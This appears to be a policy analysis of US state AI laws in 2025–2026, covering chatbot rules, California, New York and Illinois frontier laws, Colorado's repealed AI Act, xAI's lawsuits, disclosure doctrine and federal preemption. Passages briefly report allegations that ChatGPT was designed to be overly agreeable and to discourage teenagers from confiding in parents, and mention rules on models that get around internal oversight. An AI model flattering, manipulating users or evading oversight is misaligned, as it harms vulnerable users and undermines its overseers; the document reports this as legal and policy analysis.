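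A developer bears compliance costs when it sells its own chatbot. OpenAI has the same obligations as a small app company, but it can spread the cost of an age-checking system over hundreds of millions of users. Lecher reported that OpenAI backed Adam's Law. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that a companion bill would impose disproportionate costs on them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Fixed costs may help explain both positions. Legislators postponed outside audits for smaller operators, but gave them no similar relief from the age checks or the crisis protocol.

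### What anyone knows about the cost

Trade groups say the patchwork is expensive but offer no measurements. CCIA (2026), the trade association for technology companies, warned on 1 December that inconsistent definitions, obligations and enforcement standards can increase compliance costs. Its earlier figure of $600 billion was for savings to the federal government, not companies' compliance costs. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), written for start-ups, argues that the central problem is inconsistency across the rules rather than any single rule. It points out that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. That is true, but complying is much cheaper if one design satisfies every set than if each requires a separate product.

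A useful study would separate the cost of regulation from the cost of fragmentation. Let *C*(all) be what a company spends to comply with every state's law, and *C*(strictest) what it would spend if the strictest state's law applied nationwide and the others disappeared. The cost of fragmentation is the difference:

*F* = *C*(all) − *C*(strictest)

Suppose the companion app's maker spends $460,000 a year on compliance and would spend $400,000 under California's law alone. Fragmentation then costs it $60,000 a year. A federal law that copied California's would save that amount. A weaker federal law would save more, but the extra saving would come from protecting users less. For the companion app, *F* is probably small, because one design meets most of the requirements, leaving only legal monitoring, extra reports and exposure to more lawsuits. For the homework tutor, *F* could be most of the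 compliance cost.

The evidence that state laws are converging is better than the evidence on cost, though it also comes from people with a stake in the issue. Hayden's memo concludes that state laws reflect a growing consensus, contrary to the White House adviser David Sacks, who had described fifty states going in fifty directions. That finding suits the Institute for Family Studies, which wants states to stay free to protect children. Hayden read and sorted the laws, which is a fair way to show that legislators worry about the same things. It doesn't show that a company can comply with all the laws at once, and his review stops in 2025, before most of the chatbot statutes passed.

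Lawyers who advise chatbot companies agree with him about those later statutes. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states by June and called their laws "broadly similar". Brennen found that most of the 2026 chatbot laws build on those of California and New York, and that eight of the 14 came from states under Republican control. He also found a partisan split, with Republican bills more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. Gluck and Fryc, looking at much the same laws, describe a fragmented landscape in which similar systems may face different requirements. The disagreement is mostly about which provisions to look at, since the duties to disclose and to refer have converged but the definitions and age tests have not.

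### Are the states experimenting?

Defenders of state law often respond to complaints about cost by saying that legislators learn from variation. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, describe most state efforts as concrete problem-solving. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) objects that legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of the bills they pass. The objection is fair, but a single federal rule written in 2026 would have had the same problem, and there would have been no other rule to compare it to.

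Colorado is the best example of states learning from one another. In 2024 it passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination that companies and its own governor thought unworkable. About a dozen legislatures considered something similar the next year, but none enacted it. Colorado delayed its own law, then cut it back heavily in 2026, and Brennen describes a near total collapse of such broad protections. Lobbying and federal pressure surely contributed, so this doesn't prove that the law was bad. It does show that a state can make an expensive mistake without the whole country sharing it.

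The chatbot laws could provide a cleaner experiment. From January 2027, chatbots must show a fourteen-year-old a notice every hour in Washington but only every three hours in Oregon. Researchers could compare how long teenagers in each state use the app and how often they need a crisis referral. But if companies follow their lawyers' advice and build to the strictest rule, teenagers in both states will see the hourly notice, leaving nothing to compare. Legislators therefore learn less about which rules work when a patchwork is cheap to comply with. The reports that Oregon and Washington require also won't help much, because operators must give the number of referrals but not which version of the notice the user saw.

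### Does the patchwork take attention from frontier risk?

The objection that product rules take staff away from frontier safety can apply only to the few frontier developers that also sell chatbots. The companion app maker's staff would never have tested a model for help with biological weapons. At the frontier developers, lawyers, product managers and engineers who build age checks do most of the work on state chatbot laws, and few of them could evaluate a frontier model. But people who study how safeguards fail in long conversations are useful for both chatbot compliance and frontier safety. It would be evidence of a real loss if a developer postponed a dangerous-capability test because the same team was preparing a children's risk assessment. CCIA and Engine complain about cost and uncertainty, and neither gives such a case.

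Product rules may also compete with model rules for legislators' limited time. Brennen counted more than 100 companion chatbot bills in the first half of 2026 and only a handful on frontier models. Illinois was the only state to pass a full frontier law this year. Connecticut passed a chatbot law but took only whistleblower protection from the frontier template. This is weak evidence that product rules crowd out model rules, because California and New York have passed both kinds, and a chatbot bill named after a dead teenager would attract votes whether or not anyone had proposed a frontier bill. Brennen's alternative explanation is that President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which opposed state AI laws, exempted child safety and so may have steered legislators towards the subject.

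Fewer laws may also be enough to cover frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, and a rule in one large state reaches practically all of them. Ten developers and three state laws produce at most 30 combinations of company and law. If 1,000 companies offered chatbots in 15 states, there would be up to 15,000, and many of the companies would have no lawyer on staff. The ten developers can also meet their differing duties with one procedure. Reporting every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and the audit that Illinois requires doesn't conflict with either state's law.

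But a badly written frontier rule would do more damage than a badly written product rule, because a frontier developer can't easily make a separate version of its model for one state. The companion app's maker can change a timer for users in Washington, or stop selling there. A frontier developer has one set of weights and one security system, so a state that regulated how companies train or guard their models would in effect decide for the whole country. If two states made incompatible demands, the developer couldn't satisfy both by following the stricter one. The three existing laws avoid this mainly because they let developers write their own safety frameworks.

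## Do product laws set useful precedents for laws on frontier models?

A statute can serve as a loose precedent when legislators elsewhere adapt its text. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws are compatible with California's mainly because legislators copied California's law. Frontier laws have taken almost no text from product laws. Court rulings are precedents in a stricter sense, since lower courts must follow them and other courts may find them persuasive. Lawsuits over product laws therefore matter more than the laws' text, because companies could use some of the rulings against frontier laws and states could use others to defend them.

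### The veto of SB 1047

California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, went further than any existing frontier law. It would have required developers to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train before releasing them, according to The Hill. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* reports that developers would also have had to publish safety protocols and submit them to outside audits. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have needed a way to switch off models they directly controlled, and that the attorney general could have held them liable for harm from those models.

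Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. Instead, he wrote, it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions".

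The argument for regulating use isn't a strong objection to SB 1047. The model that answers billing questions for a phone company may also be able to help someone attack the company's network, and a developer can test for that ability once, before any customer builds anything. Newsom's point that smaller models may also be dangerous was better, and SB 53 doesn't answer it either. According to its findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need another law.

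Newsom also mentioned that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI. Narrow AI laws thus helped him justify rejecting a frontier law. This is evidence that narrow laws can hinder frontier laws, but it is only one governor's stated reason, and he had others. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies based on the size of the model and the company, regardless of use, so his objection to SB 1047's trigger had evidently mattered less than his objection to its duties.

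### Three laws from one template

After California's SB 1047, a working group of experts reported to Newsom on frontier AI, stressing transparency in its final report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, to rebuild SB 53 around transparency. SB 53 kept SB 1047's written safety plans but left out its new state board, shutdown requirement and liability for harm.

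The bill also lost its audit requirement, which in an earlier draft would have taken effect in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. New York City had already required bias audits for about two years, but the committee evidently didn't think there were enough auditors for frontier developers.

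The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous and how it handles a model that gets around oversight inside the company. Transparency reports give basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses, and summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers also submit confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this rule does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

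New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace its whole text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the bill in December after its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to a compromise. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her objection that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The agreed amendments became law on 27 March 2026, before any of the original duties took effect.

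Illinois's SB 315 followed on 6 July 2026. The table draws on comparisons of the laws by Morrison Foerster and in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a model distilled from one | As in California | As in California |
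| Company with the strictest duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $5 million spent on computing for one frontier model and $100 million in total | As in California | As in California |
| Harm in view | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | As in California | As in California |
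| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | No | Yes, if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | No | No |
| Outside audit | No | Yearly | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

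All three current laws also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois adopted New York's ownership disclosure statement, and both states make large developers pay towards the regulator's costs. New York also lets its regulator write further rules, and Cooley found no equivalent power in California. Illinois delayed its framework duty until 2028.

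New York's amendment shows that an enacted statute can greatly weaken a stricter bill in another state. Hochul had a text that the governor of another large state had already signed, and the RAISE Act lost its ban on dangerous releases, its audits and nine-tenths of its maximum penalties. Illinois legislators started from the same text but strengthened it, adding the audits and whistleblower protections that New York had dropped. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described the result as part of a national standard that the states were building themselves.

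### What the frontier laws took from product laws

Most of the template comes from industry practice rather than product law. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The bill's transparency reports follow the industry's "model cards". The California Legislature lists the bill's official sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. They don't include Children Now or Common Sense Media, which sponsored bills on toys and chatbots.

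The Legislature's lawyers attached a summary to SB 53 of the existing laws that the bill built on, and it mentions no rule on a consumer product (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). It describes AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. That law applies whatever the system is for, so it is closer to a model rule than a product rule. The lawyers also mention employees' right to report violations and a list of high-risk automated systems used by state agencies.

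Two small features of the frontier laws look more like borrowings. SB 53 requires developers to state a model's intended uses, as the maker of a medical device does, but attaches no consequences to the statement. New York gave its frontier law to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already receives reports of cyber incidents from the firms it supervises. This fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with banking, but the experience New York is drawing on comes from supervising companies, not from laws on AI products.

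States with product laws seem more likely to pass frontier laws. The three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all enacted rules for chatbots or AI therapy in 2025. That year, MultiState found AI laws binding private companies in only 13 states. The chance that three states picked at random would all be among those 13 is about 1 in 70. But large states with full-time legislatures and many technology lobbyists pass more laws of every kind, which would produce the same pattern even if neither kind of law influenced the other. Utah, Texas and Nevada also passed product laws in 2025 but have no frontier law.

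The order in which the laws passed does little to show whether product laws influenced frontier laws, since SB 53, a frontier law, was enacted two weeks before SB 243, a product law. Better evidence would be legislators who sponsored both kinds of bill, or committee reports on a frontier bill that cite a product law. The one clear match between the two kinds of legislation, the $500 million revenue threshold, went from a frontier law (SB 53) to a product bill (SB 1119).

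### Colorado's two laws

Colorado shows what can happen when a product law places duties on developers. Its legislators modelled SB 24-205 on a Connecticut bill and passed it on the last day of the 2024 session, a day after a veto threat had more or less killed the original, according to MultiState. The act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, which influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare, to manage the risk that these systems would discriminate.

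Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 with a letter listing his reservations (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He called the law a "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. Legislators didn't manage to, and a special session in August 2025 only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. By then Polis supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. The moratorium would also have stopped states from passing frontier laws.

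On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's AI Act. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change how it trained its Grok model and what Grok produced, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later, claiming that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between races and sexes but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. National Law Review describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

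Enforcement of Colorado's AI bias law stopped on 27 April, though no judge had found fault with the law. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had asked for the pause jointly with xAI and the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order bars him from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

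On 14 May Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189. It passed both houses by large majorities and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court grants xAI an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.

| Provision | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care on high-risk systems | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk management and impact assessments | Yes | Dropped |
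| Notices to the attorney general | Yes | Dropped |
| Notice to the person affected | Yes | Kept, before use and within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Yes | Kept |
| Correction of data and review by a human | Yes | Kept; the review only where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Yes | Kept, usually with 60 days to fix a violation first |
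| Rule for sharing liability for discrimination | No | Added, according to each company's fault |

The lawsuit probably hurried the repeal but can't have started it. Companies had been complaining about the law for two years, and a working group that Polis had convened published a proposal to amend it on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued.

For general-purpose models, the most important change is in who counts as a developer. The maker of the résumé screener counts, and must tell employers about the screener's known limits and the kinds of data it was trained on. The company that trained the underlying model counts if it designed, marketed or contracted the model for decisions such as hiring. If a customer puts the model into a screener without the company's actual knowledge, the company has no duties under the law. A model developer therefore has a reason not to ask its customers what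 they are building. The EU's rule on high-risk products instead requires the product maker and its supplier to have a written agreement.

Colorado's first law is therefore a useful precedent mainly as a warning to legislators. Its troubles do not appear to have held back frontier laws, since New York and Illinois enacted theirs while Colorado was dismantling its first law. The case also did not settle xAI's claim that training a model is protected speech, and *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026) listed it as ongoing on 1 June. If a court accepted that claim, states would find it much harder to make developers remove a dangerous tendency from a model. SB 53 and its copies don't require this, but a stronger frontier law might.

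### Is a chatbot a product?

Most defenders of the frontier laws want courts to treat AI models as products, not speech. The best-known ruling on the question came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas and expressions in its replies. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed Garcia's claim against Google as a component maker to proceed, because Garcia had alleged that Google helped build its models into the app.

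The law on components matters most for general-purpose models. Under the usual American rule, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in fitting it into a product that turns out to be defective. A developer that only sells API access to a toy company does little of the fitting. If a case like Kumma's reached court, the child's parents would probably have to show that the model itself was defective, which would be hard if it was suitable for adults.

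Garcia is a helpful but fragile precedent for governing models. The judge assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true, as judges do when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so nobody proved that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and no appeals court reviewed this one because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

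### Minnesota's ban on nudification

A Minnesota law, HF 1606, bars anyone who controls a website, app or piece of software from letting users make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. It is a product rule about one function but applies to general image generators such as xAI's. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to xAI's complaint, a company can be liable even if it didn't know what a user was doing. The penalty is up to $500,000. To avoid liability, a developer would have to make its model almost incapable of producing such images, since a filter that works 99.9% of the time would still leave it open to penalties.

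xAI sued on 27 July 2026, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. It asked for an emergency order two days later, three days before the law took effect. The court refused, and on 4 September it also refused a longer injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the court did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. xAI has appealed.

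The case therefore leaves open whether a state can forbid a model's function. The Justice Department took no position on the injunction, but it told the court that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. An appeals court could uphold the refusal to grant the injunction on grounds of delay, without deciding the constitutional question.

The ruling on delay could still help frontier laws. New York's law and Illinois's law both take effect on 1 January 2027, nine months after New York's governor signed the final text and almost six months after Illinois's did. A developer that asked for an emergency order in the last week of December would have waited much longer than xAI did. Courts in those states don't have to follow a judge in Minnesota, but they could easily find the reasoning persuasive.

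### Rulings on forced disclosure

The court cases that most threaten frontier laws are about disclosure, because those laws mostly require disclosure. When the government makes a company publish information, it regulates the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that a court might apply.

Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech such as advertising, requires a law to directly advance a substantial state interest without going further than necessary. The mildest test, named after the Supreme Court's 1985 Zauderer case, allows forced disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws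 judged by this test survive.

Courts used to routinely apply the mild test to factual disclosures by businesses. In 2018 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial subject. Companies have since argued for a broader definition of "controversial". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate and acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the danger. But in 2019 it upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones.

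The closest precedents for frontier laws are two Ninth Circuit rulings on other online products. One concerned a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that the reporting provisions raised the same First Amendment problem in every application, according to Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta*. But it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. The other ruling blocked a requirement that online services report the risks they posed to children, because it made businesses "opine on" harmful content. A frontier law that makes developers assess catastrophic risk seems uncomfortably similar to that requirement.

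xAI is now testing how far this reasoning goes for AI. It sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, the law on training data, and lost its first request in early March. The trial judge, Jesus Bernal, thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help the public compare models on the market. But he chose the intermediate test over the mild one, and warned of "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim. Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

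On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the trial court's ruling for California. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, expects the courts to side with the state. So does Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who compares an xAI win to an existential risk, unlikely but very damaging. Both are advocates, but their prediction is consistent with xAI's loss in the trial court.

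xAI also argues that AB 2013 destroys the value of its trade secrets. Frontier laws are better protected against this claim, since SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, and to tie disclosures to the product on sale. Applying their advice and the earlier rulings to SB 53 gives roughly this picture:

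| Duty under SB 53 | Closest earlier ruling | How exposed is it? |
|---|---|---|
| State a model's release date, languages and intended uses | Phone radiation warning, upheld | Little; these are plain facts about something on sale |
| Publish the company's own safety framework | Social media reports, blocked, but with a hint that existing policies are fair game | Somewhat; the company writes it, but the state chooses the subjects |
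| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Reports on risks to children, blocked | Heavily; these are judgements about a danger that experts dispute |
| Send the state confidential summaries about internal use | The same ruling | Heavily; no customer is buying anything, so the speech is hard to call commercial |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Ordinary law against deceiving customers | Little; the state isn't dictating what to say |

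A court might strike down the requirement to submit summaries on internal use even though they are confidential, because the reports on risks to children also went to the state rather than the public. The duties most vulnerable to legal challenge are also the ones that give a regulator the most information. If a court struck down only those duties, developers would still have to list the languages their models support, but the state could no longer make them explain whether a model might help with a weapon.

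### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts under general consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people towards suicide, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents things (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but an average gives little information about teenagers who spend four hours a day on it.

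One allegation concerns the model itself. The states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). To prove that, they would need records of how the company trained its models and what it knew about the results. No frontier law gives a state those records. The states would get them only if the cases got far enough for a court to order OpenAI to hand them over, and the public might never see them if the parties settled first, as in Garcia.

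A settlement is a likely outcome of the eight states' suit against OpenAI. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, which ended claims by nearly every state. Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, but the terms bind only Meta. OpenAI says it would prefer policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That position serves its interests, but it is right that a settlement sets no rule for other companies. The eight states also have less leverage than the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

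California's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face break-in is unusual because it concerns what a developer did with its models during testing, before any product existed. The state is seeking court-ordered changes as well as penalties. One of its claims is public nuisance, which has had mixed results in product cases. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids.

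If California wins its case against OpenAI, the state's courts will have recognised a duty to test dangerous models safely. SB 53 imposes no such duty, because developers write the safety plans it requires them to follow. The win would also establish through the courts some of the liability that Newsom rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. The ruling would apply to any developer with a similar lapse, regardless of its revenue or how much computing power it had used. The allegations are still unproven, and OpenAI can argue that the legislature considered the subject in 2025 and chose to require disclosure instead.

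### Which precedents help, and which endanger

The most helpful precedents for model rules are the frontier laws, since New York and Illinois could start from a text that had already passed a governor's scrutiny. Among the court cases, Garcia helps most, because a legislature that wants to regulate how a model behaves needs judges to treat that behavior as design, even though companies call it speech. Garcia carries little weight until an appeals court agrees. A win for California over the July break-in would be a more useful precedent, but that is probably years away.

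The Ninth Circuit's rulings on social media and children's services pose the greatest danger to laws on frontier models, and they already bind trial courts in California. The laws in those cases covered consumer products. Their drafters wanted companies to give opinions about harmful content and had no reason to think about AI that could help with a biological weapon. Legislators writing chatbot laws now should be more careful. SB 1119 requires operators to assess their chatbots' risks to children, which resembles the duty that the Ninth Circuit blocked. If an operator challenges it and wins, lawyers for frontier developers will be able to cite the ruling, even though it will be about children's chatbots.

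Illinois may have found a legally safer way to learn about a developer's risks, which is to audit whether the company ran the tests it promised. Such an audit produces a finding of fact, which is easier to defend in court than a summary of how dangerous the company thinks its model is.

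## Do product rules provoke federal preemption or protect states from it?

A frontier developer that opposes Illinois's audit requirement wouldn't need to defeat it in court if Congress preempted it. Members of Congress and the White House have been trying to displace state AI laws since the spring of 2025. Congress had not passed a statute doing so by early December 2026, but the laws that supporters of preemption want to displace, and those they are willing to spare, have changed several times.

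### The moratorium and the defense bill

In July 2025 the Senate rejected the part of that year's budget bill that would have imposed a moratorium on state AI laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have suspended enforcement of state laws restricting AI models, finished systems or automated decisions, but not of laws that promoted AI. It would have covered rules on the résumé screener, the companion app and the talking bear, as well as rules on the model inside them. General laws, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something* for the Institute for Law & AI, says Congress would have replaced the suspended laws with "essentially nothing".

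No state had a frontier law at the time. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan transparency act as the most significant recent proposals, and all three were still bills. The moratorium would therefore have immediately removed mostly product rules and other narrow laws, and it would have made the three frontier bills pointless.

The 99-to-1 vote makes opposition to the moratorium look more solid than it was. Senators had shortened the moratorium from ten years to five to save it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on that version with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and then abandoned it. She said Congress should pass laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act before it stopped states from protecting their citizens. After the compromise collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium.

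Republicans tried again that autumn to block enforcement of state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were circulating new language, but they soon gave up. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and suggested that a compromise might let states keep regulating some areas of AI.

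### The order of December 2025

President Trump then acted alone. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the one he signed on 11 December 2025 gives jobs to federal agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains six main instructions:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws.
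- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or make companies disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce must deny states on that list some of the remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
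- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers must draft a bill that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the order.

The order's exemption for child safety restricts only the last instruction, so the advisers' bill may not propose to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Like the Utah radio station KUER (2026), many people describe the order as exempting child safety from preemption, but the task force can still sue over a chatbot law, and Commerce can still put one on its list.

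The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it may force models to produce false results. It doesn't mention SB 53, which California had enacted that autumn, but a federal disclosure standard for AI models would affect SB 53 far more than Colorado's law. This pattern, in which a product law is the stated reason for a remedy broad enough to remove frontier laws, would show product rules hindering the governance of general-purpose models. In the courts, though, the federal government has challenged product rules first. The Justice Department's interventions in Colorado and Minnesota both concerned laws on particular uses of AI.

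In March 2026 the White House told Congress that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children. That may leave states less room than the December order, which spared state AI laws on child safety. SB 243 applies only to chatbots, so it is hard to call it generally applicable.

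### One sentence to Utah

By then the White House had already shown that the child safety exemption gave little protection to a state that wanted to regulate frontier developers. HB 286, a bill by Utah House Republican Doug Fiefia, would have made frontier companies publish both safety plans and child-protection plans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also included civil penalties and whistleblower protections. In a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable".

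Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the Utah Senate, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when asked. On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to President Trump, urging him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states and pointing to the exemption in his order, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). AI safety advocates in Utah paid for billboards targeting David Sacks, the White House AI adviser.

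The bill still failed. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). She supported the bill and may overstate the memo's effect, since many bills fail without federal intervention. But Axios reported in April that White House officials went on to press Republican lawmakers in other states to change their AI bills, so they evidently thought the method worked.

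HB 286 combined a frontier law with a child safety law, but adding child safety didn't protect the frontier provisions. The administration never said which part it objected to. McKell's remark about national security suggests it was the rules on frontier companies, because it is hard to see how a child-protection plan would pose such a threat. Republican states have since passed chatbot laws with much less trouble, enacting eight of the 14 that Brennen counted by July. No Republican state has passed a frontier law.

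### Two offers in June

Attitudes in Washington changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. According to Bullock, administration officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to consider licensing AI models before release. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that Mythos had motivated her to work on a bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner.

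On 4 June they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and hire licensed auditors. In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate AI model development. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the preempted laws as "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The clause exempted general laws, common law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

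Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The article notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The word is partly fair, because the draft would have copied much of SB 53 into federal law and let state attorneys general enforce those provisions. But it would also have barred states from making the rules stricter for three years.

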